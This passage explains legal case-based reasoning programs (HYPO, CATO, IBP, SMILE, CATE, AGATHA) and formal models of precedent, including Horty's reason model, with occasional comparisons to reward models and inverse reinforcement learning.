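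The logical model changes how much a distinction matters. In *Lemonade*, leaving aside which factors are weak, Mason has the only factor on maintaining secrecy (the security measures) and the only one on use of the information (the identical products). Each side has one factor on the value of the information and one on the confidential relationship. The distillery was able to emphasize the absence of a factor for improper means, but Mason can still show misappropriation through the confidential relationship. The case therefore depends on whether a recipe that anyone could work out was valuable, and whether telling the representative about it created or destroyed a duty of confidence.

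Brüninghaus and Ashley compared IBP with versions of HYPO and CATO that predicted outcomes, and with several learning methods. Bench-Capon reports these results:

| Method | Wrong predictions | Cases with no prediction | Correct, out of all cases | Correct, out of cases predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 15 | 1 | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Rule learning | Not reported | Not reported | 88% | Not reported |
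| Naive Bayes | 25 | 0 | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| CATO | 19 | 22 | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| HYPO | 9 | 50 | 68.3% | 93.4% |

Naive Bayes is a statistical method that treats each factor as a separate piece of evidence, and rule learning searches the data for if-then rules. Bench-Capon gives the number of cases as 184, but the counts for IBP, Naive Bayes and HYPO each add up to 186, and those for CATO add up to 193. Differences of about a point therefore mean little.

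Brüninghaus and Ashley report that IBP was more accurate than all its competitors and that the differences were statistically significant. Removing parts of the program showed that the logical model and the comparison of cases both contributed to its accuracy. But the comparison with HYPO depends on how one counts the cases in which a program makes no prediction. HYPO was right slightly more often than IBP when it made a prediction, but IBP made predictions in 49 more cases. Overall, IBP made 43 more correct predictions and 6 more wrong ones. If coin tosses had decided the cases in which HYPO made no prediction, it would have been right in about 82% of all cases. That is a poor result for a forecasting program, but HYPO was not designed to forecast, and someone who can pass difficult cases to a human judge might prefer its 9 errors to IBP's 15. A standard reward model gives every answer a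 score, so it has no equivalent of "no prediction".

The learning methods did nearly as well. They also used factors that experts had defined and assigned, so people had done much of the difficult work before any of the programs ran. Later programs have matched or beaten IBP, including one that got 31 of 32 cases right, but most of the case analyses are not available to other researchers. With 32 cases, a single mistake changes the score by about 3 percentage points.

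### Finding the factors in an opinion

None of these programs could read a judgment, so someone had to go through each opinion and assign its factors. Brüninghaus and Ashley (1999), in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, describe this labour as a serious obstacle to wider use. Their remedy was SMILE (Smart Index Learner), a program that would learn from cases people had already analysed how to find factors.

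The researchers had first tried standard methods for classifying text, which treat a document as an unordered collection of words. For most factors, these methods could not reliably identify the opinions in which the factor applied. An opinion is usually 2 to 20 pages long and may cover jurisdiction, procedure and claims other than the trade secret one, but the evidence for a factor often takes up only a sentence or two. With thousands of examples, a statistical method might have learned to ignore the irrelevant text, but CATO had only about 150 cases.

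Small words also matter more in opinions than in most texts. The evidence that Mason's drink was unique is a statement that nobody could order it anywhere else. Text classifiers often discard words like "not" because they are common, and without such words the statement could just as well mean that the drink was on sale everywhere. Judges also discuss evidence both for and against a factor, so an opinion may mention security measures at length and then conclude that there were none.

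SMILE therefore learned from single sentences. Brüninghaus and Ashley marked the sentences that showed a factor in short summaries of about 120 cases and used them to train a decision tree. The tree classifies a sentence by applying a series of tests to its words. They also gave the program a legal thesaurus so it could treat "covenant" and "contract" as equivalent. The thesaurus clearly helped with unique products and with defendants who knew the information was confidential. It did not help with security measures, probably because these range from locks to briefcase checks and share little legal vocabulary.

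In tests on six factors, 30% to 61% of the program's detections were correct, depending on the factor, and it found 50% to 82% of the cases in which each factor applied. The conditions were favourable, because the summaries were about a page long and the people who wrote them had CATO's factors in mind. Brüninghaus and Ashley also left out factors they expected to be even harder to detect, such as an agreement that was not specific enough, which appeared in just five cases and is hard for people to spot too.

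Later versions of SMILE replaced names with roles such as "plaintiff" and recorded who did what to whom. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) combined the two programs, so that SMILE found the factors in a summary and IBP predicted the result from them. According to Bench-Capon, the combination's accuracy was much closer to 70%, whereas IBP was more than 90% accurate when people had assigned the factors. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from finding the factors rather than predicting the result.

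Language models process text far better than SMILE did, and researchers have since tested them on CATO's hierarchy. But Zhang and Ashley's experiment also had favourable conditions, because each story was built around a single factor. A real opinion contains several factors, some of them disputed, and may not state any of them outright.

### What the analyst settles in advance

Factors make cases easy to compare because the analyst has already answered some of the questions that lawyers argue about, such as where a scale stops favouring one side. CATO's factor for security measures covers everything on HYPO's eight-step scale except the lowest step, and its factor for disclosure to outsiders applies whether the plaintiff told 100 people or 6,000. Mason and Boeing both have the factor for security measures, so in CATO the distillery cannot argue that Boeing's were stricter, however large the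 gap, as it could in HYPO. Bench-Capon accepts the simplification for CATO's purposes, because the program teaches students to use differences between cases, and they can practise this without learning to assign factors.

The same fact can sometimes be argued for either side. The summary of Mason's case includes his claim that he made the disclosure in exchange for the distillery's promise to use him and his band in a sales promotion. CATO's analysts marked this sentence as showing disclosure in negotiations, a factor for the defendant. Mason's lawyer could use the same sentence to argue that the distillery had struck a bargain and broken it. None of the 26 factors captures that argument, so the program can't make it. A similar difficulty arises when the sole developer of a product leaves to join a competitor. CATO counts this for the defendant, since it may be reasonable for such people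 to take their knowledge with them. A plaintiff could reply that hiring the one person who knows a secret is an obvious way to get it. IBP does not use this factor.

Analysts can also differ over which factors a case contains. In 1999 Brüninghaus and Ashley listed five factors for Mason's case, and three years later Desai and Ashley listed six, adding a factor for identical products. The later list may correct an oversight in the earlier one. The extra factor doesn't affect the distillery's four distinctions, but Mason needs it to answer the point about restricted materials. It is also the only factor in the case that bears on whether the distillery used the recipe.

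Henderson and Bench-Capon, in *A Model of the Development of Distinctions in Case Law*, make the broader objection that programs like HYPO take their distinctions from an initial analysis of the whole area of law, which fixes them before the reasoning starts. In an older account of legal reasoning, which they associate with the legal scholar Edward Levi, courts discover and refine distinctions as new cases arrive. The objection applies with more force to CATO, which fixes the thresholds as well. Neither program could have matched the coffee urn with the car unless someone had already listed hidden danger as a feature.

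Fixed directions do protect CATO from misleading patterns, as they protected HYPO, and they allow it to correct a student who cites the uniqueness of Mason's drink against Mason. A value learner could get the same benefit only if its features keep their direction from one case to the next. Bribing a competitor's employee almost always counts against the person who did it. The length of a chatbot's reply can count either way, because detail helps a user who needs an explanation and annoys one who asked for a date. A developer could replace length with two narrower factors that keep their direction, "necessary detail" for the reply and "padding" against it. But someone would then have to decide whether each paragraph of a reply was detail or padding, and that judgment is much of what the annotators were supposed to teach the system.

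## The wild-animal cases and explaining decisions by the values they serve

HYPO and CATO can show that two cases share a factor, but not why a court should care about it. Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, raised this objection at a conference in Amsterdam in 1993. The gap matters most when each side has a precedent and each can distinguish the other's. According to Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues in *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*, Berman and Hafner proposed asking what purpose the decision would serve. They worked from three old property cases that many American law students read in their first property course.

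### A fox, some ducks and a shoal of pilchards

In *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805), Post was chasing a fox across open land with horse and hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued and lost because he had never possessed the fox.

In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707), Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond with decoys and selling them. Out of malice, Hickeringill fired guns from outside Keeble's land to scare the ducks away. Keeble won, although he had not caught the ducks either.

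*Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844) was a dispute between two commercial fishermen, which Hitchens won. Young had spread a net about half a mile long and had closed all but a few dozen feet of it when Hitchens sped into the gap, spread his own net and took the fish.

In a HYPO-style argument that treats *Young* as undecided, Hitchens cites *Pierson*, because Young had not caught the fish. Young replies that he was earning a living and Post was not, and cites *Keeble* to show that a plaintiff can win without a catch. Hitchens answers that Keeble owned the pond, and that Hickeringill acted out of malice, not competition. Each side has now distinguished the other's precedent, and the program has no further moves.

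In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon demonstrates the deadlock by ranking combinations of factors. He assumes that an extra factor for one side always strengthens that side, then adds the rankings that *Pierson* and *Keeble* imply. The combined rankings are consistent whichever fisherman wins.

The judges' opinions also give purposes for the decisions, which the factors leave out. The majority in *Pierson* wanted certainty, because letting people sue over animals they had merely seen or chased would be "a fertile source of quarrels". One judge dissented, arguing that killing foxes was useful enough for the law to protect it. The court in *Keeble* wanted to encourage people who supplied the nation's markets with food. That purpose favours neither side in *Young*, since the same fish reach the market whoever lands them. That leaves only certainty to decide the case, and it favours Hitchens.

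### Building a theory from the outcomes

Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, turn this kind of explanation into a procedure. An analyst first links each factor to the side it favours and to a value that a decision for that side would serve:

| Factor | Side favoured | Value served | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal | Defendant | Certainty (fewer lawsuits) | All three |
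| Plaintiff was earning a living | Plaintiff | Productivity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Property | *Keeble* |
| Defendant was earning a living | Defendant | Productivity | *Young* |

Each side then builds a theory by choosing cases and factors. Each factor in the theory becomes a rule that gives a reason, though not a conclusive one, to decide for the side the factor favours. Several factors for the same side can also form a combined rule. A theory explains a case if it has a rule for the winner that applies to the facts and ranks above every opposing rule that also applies.

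Those rankings come from past outcomes. Suppose a case contains a set of factors F₁ for the winner and a set F₂ for the loser, and the theory has a rule for each. To explain the result, the theory must rank the first rule higher:

F₁ ≻ F₂, and therefore V(F₁) ≻ V(F₂)

Here ≻ means "is preferred to", and V(F) is the set of values that the factors in F serve. The second half of the line lets a theory go beyond its precedents, because a preference between values applies to any factors that serve those values, including combinations that no court has ranked.

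Hitchens can begin with a very small theory, which contains *Pierson* and the rule that a plaintiff who has not caught the animal loses. No other rule conflicts with this one, so the theory explains *Pierson* and implies that Hitchens keeps the fish.

Young responds by adding *Keeble* and the factor for the plaintiff's livelihood. Both rules apply to Keeble, who won, so livelihood must outrank the failure to catch the ducks, which means that productivity is preferred to certainty. Young was also earning a living, so he should win too. His theory is better than Hitchens's first theory because it explains both *Pierson* and *Keeble*.

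Hitchens can answer with either of the two remaining factors. One is that Keeble owned the land. If Keeble won because he was earning a living on his own property, the case shows only that productivity and property together outrank certainty. This blocks Young's argument, but to win, Hitchens also needs a preference for certainty over productivity, which neither precedent supports.

The other way is to accept that productivity outranks certainty and point out that Hitchens was earning a living too. A decision for him would serve both certainty and productivity, while a decision for Young would serve only productivity. Hitchens then needs only a preference for both values together over one of them. Berman and Hafner thought the judges in *Young* had reasoned this way.

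### Two theories that fit the same cases

Once the court has decided for Hitchens, both of his theories explain all three cases. They can be called the land theory and the competition theory:

| | Land theory | Competition theory |
|---|---|---|
| Factor left out | Defendant's livelihood | Plaintiff's land |
| Preference needed for *Keeble* | {productivity, property} ≻ certainty | productivity ≻ certainty |
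| Preference needed for *Young* | certainty ≻ productivity | {certainty, productivity} ≻ productivity |
| Keeble's facts, but on common land | Defendant wins | Plaintiff wins |

The last row is a hypothetical case from Bench-Capon and Sartor, who use it to compare the competition theory with a version of the land theory that keeps all four factors. The shorter version of the land theory used here gives the same answer. Someone who hunts ducks for a living on common land would win under one theory and lose under the other, and the three outcomes don't show which theory is right.

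Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest several tests for choosing between theories. A theory should explain as many precedents as possible, though recent decisions and those from higher courts may count for more. It should be consistent, so it must not rank productivity above certainty and also certainty above productivity, either directly or through a chain of other preferences. It should also use few factors and rely as little as possible on preferences that no precedent supports.

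The two theories do equally well on the first three tests. Both explain every case, both are consistent, and each uses three factors, four rules and two preferences between values. Before the decision in *Young*, the competition theory has an advantage on the fourth test. Its added preference is also arbitrary, but easier to accept, because serving two values is usually better than serving only one of them. After the decision, this advantage disappears, because supporters of either theory can cite *Young* for the preference that theory had to add.

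Simplicity is also a doubtful basis for choosing a theory here. If a theory leaves out a factor, an opponent can put it back, as Hitchens did when he answered Young by mentioning the land. Bench-Capon and Sartor conclude that the choice between a simple theory and a complete one depends on whether past courts used the factor, which requires reading the full text of their decisions. According to Bench-Capon, the opinion in *Keeble* makes it very clear that the deciding issue was the plaintiff's trade and not his land. This evidence, which a list of factors and outcomes does not contain, favours the competition theory.

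The opinions also give reason to doubt the list of factors. Nothing in the table favours Post, so *Pierson* looks like an easy case, but one judge would have decided it for Post. Including a factor for getting rid of vermin would have shown the conflict. Bench-Capon also questions whether hunting on one's own land has much to do with property, because wild animals wander from one person's land to another's.

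### Comparing combinations of values

A theory often has to compare one group of values with another, and researchers disagree about how to do it. Even the principle that promoting more values is better than promoting fewer can fail. Bench-Capon and Sartor note that two values may interfere with each other, so that promoting both is worse than promoting one.

Prakken proposed a general rule for comparing sets of values. One set beats another if, for every value that only the second set contains, the first has a more important one that the second lacks. Suppose property ranks above productivity, and productivity above certainty. A poacher catches a saleable animal on someone else's land. A decision for the poacher would serve productivity and certainty, while a decision for the landowner would serve property. Prakken's rule favours the landowner, which seems right. But under this rule property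 would outweigh any number of lesser values, and Bench-Capon and Sartor doubt that a more important value always does so.

In *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon question whether a single ranking of values can cover a whole area of law. In trade-secret law, a competitor who discovers information legitimately may use it, no matter how valuable it is. On that issue, the freedom to make discoveries outranks the worth of the information. Other issues may need other rankings, or a balance in which the amount of each value matters. Sometimes the law requires both values instead of ranking them, as with the worth of a trade secret and the efforts to protect it.

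### A baseball in the crowd

*Popov v Hayashi* tests the method on a dispute over a baseball rather than a hunted animal. In October 2001 Barry Bonds hit his 73rd home run of the season, a record, into the stands in San Francisco. Alex Popov stopped the ball with his glove, but a crowd knocked him to the ground before he had secured it. Patrick Hayashi, whom the crowd had also forced to the ground, picked it up, and Popov sued him for it.

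The three animal cases are relevant to the baseball because, as Bench-Capon explains, people were pursuing the ball and the animals alike. The purposes behind those decisions apply to the baseball to different degrees. Certainty matters for the ball as it did for the fox, because a rule that gave the ball to whoever touched it first would also encourage quarrels. Productivity matters much less, since few people catch home runs for a living.

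Popov is in the same position as Post on Bench-Capon and Sartor's four factors. He was not earning a living or standing on his own land, and he had not secured the ball. Hayashi would therefore get the ball under both the land theory and the competition theory. The judge instead ordered the two men to sell it and divide the money equally. Popov had not shown he ever had full control of the ball, but the crowd had unlawfully stopped him from completing the catch, and Hayashi had done nothing wrong.

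To reproduce this decision, an analyst would have to add a factor for the crowd's violence and a value that explains why it matters. The theory would also need a third outcome, because Bench-Capon and Sartor's model allows only a win for one side or the other. Values helped to identify what the old cases had in common with the new one, but none of those three cases contained the consideration that changed the result.

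The factor for an uncaught animal also doesn't show how close Popov came to catching the ball. Bench-Capon and Sartor instead propose a scale of control with six steps: no contact, seeing the animal, starting it, wounding it, mortally wounding it and capturing it. An analyst can turn this scale into a factor by choosing a threshold, and the choice can change which side the facts favor. Post's chase favors Pierson if the factor is "not caught", but would favor Post if it were "gave chase". The scale would need new steps for a baseball, since wounding doesn't apply, but it could at least distinguish a ball in the glove from a ball in the air.

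*Thirty years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2012 journal issue in which researchers applied several methods of modelling legal argument to this one case so that readers could compare the methods.

### Programs that build theories

Three cases can illustrate the method but are too few to measure how well it works. Researchers tested it on trade-secret law, for which Atkinson and Bench-Capon list five values: reasonable efforts to protect information, its material worth, respect for confidential relationships, the avoidance of questionable means, and the freedom to use legitimate ones. Five values can form 31 combinations, so there are at most 465 pairs of combinations to rank. This could take far less work than ranking the millions of pairs of factor combinations that CATO allows.

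*An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2005) describes CATE (Case Theory Editor). The user chooses the cases, factors and preferences, and CATE converts the resulting theory into a program that decides cases. If a new preference would make the theory inconsistent, CATE warns the user and does not add it. CATE also labels each preference between rules as coming from a precedent, a preference between values, or the user's own decision to add it without support. Someone who disagrees with a result can therefore see which preferences rest on decided cases.

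Chorley and Bench-Capon used CATE to examine whether values can predict the relative importance of factors, whether some factors serve a value more strongly than others, and whether several factors serving the same value add up. The original method had left these questions open. Bench-Capon reports that theories of this kind correctly predicted the outcomes of more than 90% of cases, about the same as IBP.

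With CATE, people still had to build the theories. Chorley and Bench-Capon automated that step in *AGATHA* (Argument Agent for Theory Automation). The program starts from one disputed case and a set of precedents. It generates the moves each side could make, such as citing or distinguishing a case, and each move changes the theory in a defined way. It can play both sides, and it searches the possible sequences of moves until it can't find a better theory. Because there are so many sequences, it uses standard search methods to focus on the promising ones.

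AGATHA's theories were better than the ones people had built with CATE, and they explained cases about as well as IBP did, even though IBP relies on a logical model of trade-secret law and AGATHA does not. However, experts still supplied the factors and linked them to values. AGATHA also scores theories only by how many cases they explain and how simple they are. The land theory and the competition theory tie on both, so a search guided only by these tests could end with either.

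Another extension lets factors and values count by degrees. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon placed CATO's factors on seven scales from 0 to 10, each tied to one of the five values. Their program did better than earlier versions that treated factors as either present or absent, mainly because it dealt better with information that was only partly open to reverse engineering. It reached 96.8% accuracy after the researchers corrected the factors in two cases that an earlier analysis had questioned.

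Sartor and colleagues include Matthias Grabmair's VJAP (Value Judgment-based Argumentative Prediction) in the later research on values. VJAP learns trade-offs between values by giving a numerical weight to each factor's effect on each value and adjusting the weights to fit the outcomes of past trade-secret lawsuits. It then builds arguments for both sides and uses the weights to predict which will prevail. Unlike a ranking, which only puts values in order, weights allow for cases where a large gain in a less important value can make up for a small loss in a more important one.

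### Inferring values from choices

Fitting weights to decisions is close to what AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's choices and infers the reward that would make those choices sensible. The wild-animal cases show that the two methods share a problem. Let c, p and r be the weights of certainty, productivity and property. As in the Bradley–Terry model, let the probability that the plaintiff wins be σ of the plaintiff's total minus the defendant's. The differences are:

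*Pierson*: −c

*Keeble*: p + r − c

*Young*: p − (c + p) = −c

Productivity cancels out in *Young* because both fishermen were earning a living. The three outcomes therefore depend only on c and on the sum of p and r. Any division of that sum between productivity and property fits them equally well. For example, set c to 2 and the sum to 4:

| Case | Probability that the plaintiff wins, p = 4 and r = 0 | Probability that the plaintiff wins, p = 1 and r = 3 |
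|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| *Keeble* | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| *Young* | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Keeble's facts, but on common land | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The first set of weights matches the competition theory and the second matches the land theory. More cases with the same combinations of factors would not help to choose between them, just as more long corrections would not have helped with the chatbot. A decision about ducks on common land would help, and so would the opinion in *Keeble*. Annotators could judge the missing case, as they could judge one of HYPO's hypotheticals, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing. That is easy here because there are only three values and all of them have been named, whereas a reward model's learned features usually have no names.

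Inverse reinforcement learning has a further difficulty that theory construction avoids. A reward of zero for everything makes every choice equally good, so it is compatible with any behaviour. Under Bench-Capon and Sartor's definition, a theory that includes opposing factors but no preferences cannot explain *Keeble*, because the two sides' rules defeat each other. A theory must therefore include a preference wherever its factors conflict.

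Both methods also have to assume that the choices reflect the chooser's values. If their theory cannot otherwise explain a decision, Bench-Capon and Sartor infer that the court preferred one rule to another. But if the court made a mistake, they attribute to it a preference it never had. The three decisions also came from three courts in two countries over 137 years, and Bench-Capon and Sartor accept that the ranking of values can differ between places and change over time. Yet a theory that explains all three decisions assigns the courts a single ranking, much as a reward model learns a single set of scores from annotators who may disagree.

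## The reason model and what decided cases force on the next one

HYPO and CATO generate arguments and IBP predicts results, but none of these programs determines when earlier decisions leave a court no choice. Formal models of precedential constraint determine this by specifying the limits that a case base puts on the decision in a new case. The models differ on whether those limits depend on the earlier court's reason or only on its verdict, so comparing them shows how much a reason adds to the verdict.

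### Turning a precedent into rules

Until the early 1990s, American researchers mostly wrote programs that compared cases, while European researchers mostly translated legislation into logical rules. Prakken and Sartor (1998), in *Modelling reasoning with precedents in a formal dialogue game*, connected the two approaches by translating cases into rules as well. Bench-Capon, in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models*, illustrates the translation with a case that the defendant won. Factors A and B favoured the plaintiff, and factors D and E favoured the defendant:

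Rule 1: A and B → plaintiff wins

Rule 2: D and E → defendant wins

Priority: Rule 2 ≻ Rule 1

Each rule contains every factor for its side, so it expresses the strongest argument that side had. Both rules apply to the case, and the priority records which one prevailed. Suppose a new case has only A, D and E. The defendant's argument is as strong as before and the plaintiff's is weaker, so the defendant should win again.

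This inference assumes that an extra factor never weakens the side it favours, which is not always true. For example, hot weather might be a reason to go jogging and rain a reason to stay in, but rain on a hot day might be a reason to go. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) handles this example by treating "hot and wet" as a separate factor.

Prakken and Sartor used the rules in a formal game between two players. Prakken (1998) writes in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation* that the game is meant to test a claim, whereas HYPO was meant to produce realistic disputes. A player can broaden a rule by dropping one of its conditions. For example, under one rule, a person has not changed their home for tax purposes if their company is domestic, their absence was short and they are a domestic citizen. A player arguing about a foreign citizen can drop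 the citizenship condition, and the opponent can answer that the broader rule should not cover foreigners. Bench-Capon objects that nothing justifies the broadening until a judge accepts it. The game also relies on the user to say whether the opponent's distinction succeeds.

### Adding the court's reason

The philosopher John Horty developed a model in which the deciding court determines how broad the winner's rule is. The first version appeared in 2011 and drew on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, and Horty (2025) gives a book-length account. In this "reason model", a case has three parts:

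(F, R, s)

F is the set of factors in the case, and s is the winning side. R is the court's reason, a set of factors from F that all favour s. R may leave out some of the winner's factors, because the court may have thought fewer were enough. All of the loser's factors count, because R prevailed over all of them.

Each decision ranks some sets of factors above others. For any set X of factors favouring the winner and any set Y favouring the loser:

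X ≻ Y if X contains all of R and F contains all of Y

If reason R was enough to win, then R with extra support would also have been enough, and so would R against weaker opposition. A case base is inconsistent if its decisions rank reason X above reason Y and also Y above X. A court with a consistent case base must choose an outcome and a reason that keep the case base consistent. If only one outcome allows this, the precedents force that outcome. Case bases that are already inconsistent need a different definition of when an outcome is forced.

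Suppose a trade-secret precedent has three factors. The defendant deceived the plaintiff (P1), the plaintiff had taken security measures (P2), and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders (D1). The court rules for the plaintiff and gives the deception as its reason. So R is {P1}, and the decision establishes that {P1} ≻ {D1}.

In a new case, the defendant deceived the plaintiff (P1) and bribed an employee (P3). The plaintiff had disclosed the secret (D1) and had taken no security measures. The only possible reason for the defendant is {D1}, so a decision for the defendant would mean that {D1} ≻ {P1, P3}. But the precedent implies that {P1, P3} ≻ {D1}, because {P1, P3} includes the deception, P1. The court must therefore decide for the plaintiff.

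If the first court had given no reason, the later court would be free to decide either way. The precedent would show only that deception and security measures together outweigh disclosure, and the new plaintiff took no security measures.

Suppose a later case involves deception (P1), disclosure (D1) and a product open to reverse engineering (D2). The court may follow the precedent and hold that {P1} ≻ {D1, D2}. Or it may distinguish the precedent and decide for the defendant because the product is open to reverse engineering, so that {D2} ≻ {P1}. Both decisions are consistent with the precedent. But the court may not decide for the defendant because of the disclosure alone, since the first court held that deception outweighs disclosure. For the same kind of reason, the recipient of the trust property could not rely on good faith.

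The court's stated reason affects later cases. If the court decides for the defendant because of reverse engineering alone, a later defendant must win when the only factors are deception for the plaintiff and reverse engineering for the defendant. If it relies on both reverse engineering and disclosure, that later case remains open. Following the precedent also changes the law, because it establishes that deception outweighs the two defence factors together.

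In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken proves that a simple check gives the same answers as the reason model when the case base is consistent. A precedent forces its result on a new case if there are no relevant differences between them. A relevant difference is either a factor in the precedent's reason that the new case lacks, or a factor for the losing side that appears only in the new case. Prakken also proves that if a new case has relevant differences from two precedents with opposite outcomes, neither set of differences contains the other, so set inclusion cannot show which precedent is closer.

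### Four models of precedent

The legal theorist Larry Alexander had earlier distinguished three accounts of how precedents bind. In the natural model, a court considers an earlier decision as it would any other event, and the decision has no special authority. In the rule model, the earlier court lays down a rule, and later courts must apply it wherever its conditions hold unless they have the power to overrule it. In the result model, a precedent binds only in a fortiori cases, whatever reason the court gave. For the two new trade-secret cases, these models and the reason model give different answers:

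| Model | Deception and bribery against disclosure | Deception against disclosure and reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Court decides on the merits | Court decides on the merits |
| Rule | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| Result | Either side may win | Either side may win |
| Reason | Plaintiff must win | Either side may win |

The reason model comes closest to what courts do. Under the natural model, a lower court could ignore a ruling it disliked. The rule model lets a court avoid a rule only by overruling it, so it doesn't allow distinguishing. The result model allows distinguishing but makes the court's written reasons irrelevant to what binds later courts. The result model is the special case of the reason model in which the reason includes every factor favoring the winner.

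### Changing a rule without breaking it

Many legal theorists accept a fifth account, which Horty calls the standard model, that treats precedents as rules but allows later courts to modify them. Horty's *Introduction* to the 2025 book illustrates it with two parents, Jack and Jo, who treat each other's decisions as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks to stay up too. He has done his chores but has not done his homework or finished his dinner. Jack refuses because of the homework.

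Max could complain that Jo's decision created a rule that children aged nine or over may stay up. Under the standard model, Jack can reply by adding an exception for children who have not done their homework. But if Jack can rewrite Jo's rule whenever he dislikes the result, the rule doesn't seem to bind him.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, answered with the two conditions that limited the later court in the trust case. The court may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still support the original decision and any later ones that relied on it. Jack's homework exception meets both conditions. A new rule that girls may stay up would fail the first, because it would cover a seven-year-old girl and Jo's rule does not. Limiting the rule to children who have finished their dinner would fail the second, because Emma had not finished hers.

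These conditions prevent a court from making some changes to a rule even if it thinks they would be improvements. Horty explains this limit by proving that the standard model and the reason model are equivalent. The modifications that Raz and Simpson allow are the ones that respect the rankings in earlier decisions. Jo ranked being nine above an unfinished dinner. Jack's exception ranks unfinished homework above being nine, which is consistent with Jo's decision, but requiring a finished dinner would reverse Jo's ranking.

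Although the two models permit the same decisions, Horty prefers the reason model, partly because it separates distinguishing from overruling more clearly. A court adds to the ranking when it distinguishes a precedent and rejects part of that ranking when it overrules one.

Alexander and the legal scholar Emily Sherwin, who defend the rule model, object that Raz's conditions do not constrain judges, because a judge can always find an equivalent wording that satisfies them. Jack could say, for instance, that children of nine or over may stay up unless they leave their dinner on any night after Emma's. This narrows Jo's rule and still lets Emma stay up, but from then on it works just like the dinner requirement that the conditions were supposed to forbid.

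The reason model blocks this trick, because an exception must rest on a factor that favours the other side, and the date is not a reason to send a child to bed. But this depends on which factors are on the list. If Jack can argue successfully that school nights should count as a factor, he may be able to distinguish Emma's case. A court can also recognize new factors, so we can use the model to work out how much a precedent constrains the court only once the relevant factors are settled.

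### A shared ranking of reasons

Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) argues that courts are best understood as building a social ranking of reasons, rather than as creating and modifying rules. Many courts add to the ranking piece by piece, each responding to the circumstances of a particular case. Horty's book defends this as a sensible way to combine the values of different judges, though not necessarily the best one. Canavotto and Horty have since applied the model to machine ethics.

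A reward model also combines many people's judgements, but it weighs them all together. In the reason model, the first court to decide an open question settles it for later courts, even if most of their judges would have decided differently. The decision stands until a court with the authority to overrule it does so. The case about reverse engineering could go either way, so the position of later plaintiffs may depend on which judge heard it. The advantage is that later parties can find out what the first court decided and why.

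The ranking has gaps that numerical weights would fill. Suppose courts have decided that reverse engineering outweighs deception, that deception outweighs disclosure, and that disclosure outweighs security measures. A new case has security measures for the plaintiff and reverse engineering for the defendant. If each factor had a numerical weight, reverse engineering would have to outweigh security measures. Under the reason model the case is open, because no court has compared these two factors directly. Bench-Capon had earlier combined precedents into a single ordering, which allows comparisons to be chained in this way. Whether they should be chained depends on whether the courts were applying one stable set of weights, which the decisions alone don't establish.

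The reason model does not count factors either. Horty and Bench-Capon explain that one factor can outweigh several and the number of factors depends partly on how an analyst describes the facts. They also assume that each court gives one clear reason. In practice, a court may give several reasons or none, and judges in a majority may agree on the result for different reasons.

The philosopher Adam Rigoni has extended the model to allow several reasons for one decision. He also points out that some precedents supply a test instead of ranking reasons. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered whether two states could give public money to religious primary schools. It introduced a three-part test and found both programmes unconstitutional. Later courts needed the test to know which issues to consider, which they could not have learned from a ranking of factors.

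### How few cases the precedents settle

CATO has 13 factors for each side, so each side has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets of factors, which gives 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 possible comparisons between the two sides. Some of these are impossible. For example, no case can have both the factor for security measures and the factor for having none. Excluding that combination removes a quarter of the total and leaves about 50 million.

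One precedent settles many comparisons at once. If its reason contains k factors and the loser had m factors, it settles this many:

2^(13 − k) × 2^m

The first term counts the sets that contain the whole reason, and the second counts the sets that contain nothing new for the loser. In *Boeing v. Sierracin*, which Tony Mason cited in the dispute over his cocktail recipe, five factors favored the plaintiff, who won, and two favored the defendant. The result model treats all five as the reason, so k is 5 and the case settles 1,024 comparisons, or one in 65,536. If the court had relied only on the agreement not to disclose, k would be 1 and the case would settle 16,384 comparisons, or one in 4,096. Each factor that the court leaves out of its reason doubles the number of comparisons the case settles.

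Even so, most comparisons would remain open. If all 148 of CATO's cases were like *Boeing* and none overlapped, they would settle about 0.2% of the 67 million comparisons under the result model. With a single factor as the reason in each case, they would settle about 3.6%. Real disputes are not spread evenly over the possible combinations, so precedents may settle a larger share of the cases that reach court. But Bench-Capon thinks settling every conflict would probably take more cases than courts have ever decided.

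Where precedents do not force a result, a court has to weigh the reasons for itself while keeping to the rankings that earlier courts have established. Horty calls this constrained natural reasoning. The 2025 book sets out the process in default logic, a logic for rules with exceptions. It also covers precedents that are persuasive but not binding, and vague everyday terms whose meaning people settle gradually as they apply them to new cases.

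### Precedents on scales

In their tax residence example, Prakken and Sartor replaced the length of an absence with two factors, long absence and short absence. They saw no theoretical obstacle to using dimensions instead. Bench-Capon disagreed. Suppose one taxpayer was abroad for 12 months and has two other factors in their favour, while another was abroad for 20 months and has only one of those factors. Without a precedent, nobody can tell whose case is stronger, because the extra factor may or may not make up for the shorter absence. Prakken and Sartor's translation gets much of its power from ranking arguments for the same side before consulting any precedents, which is impossible in this example.

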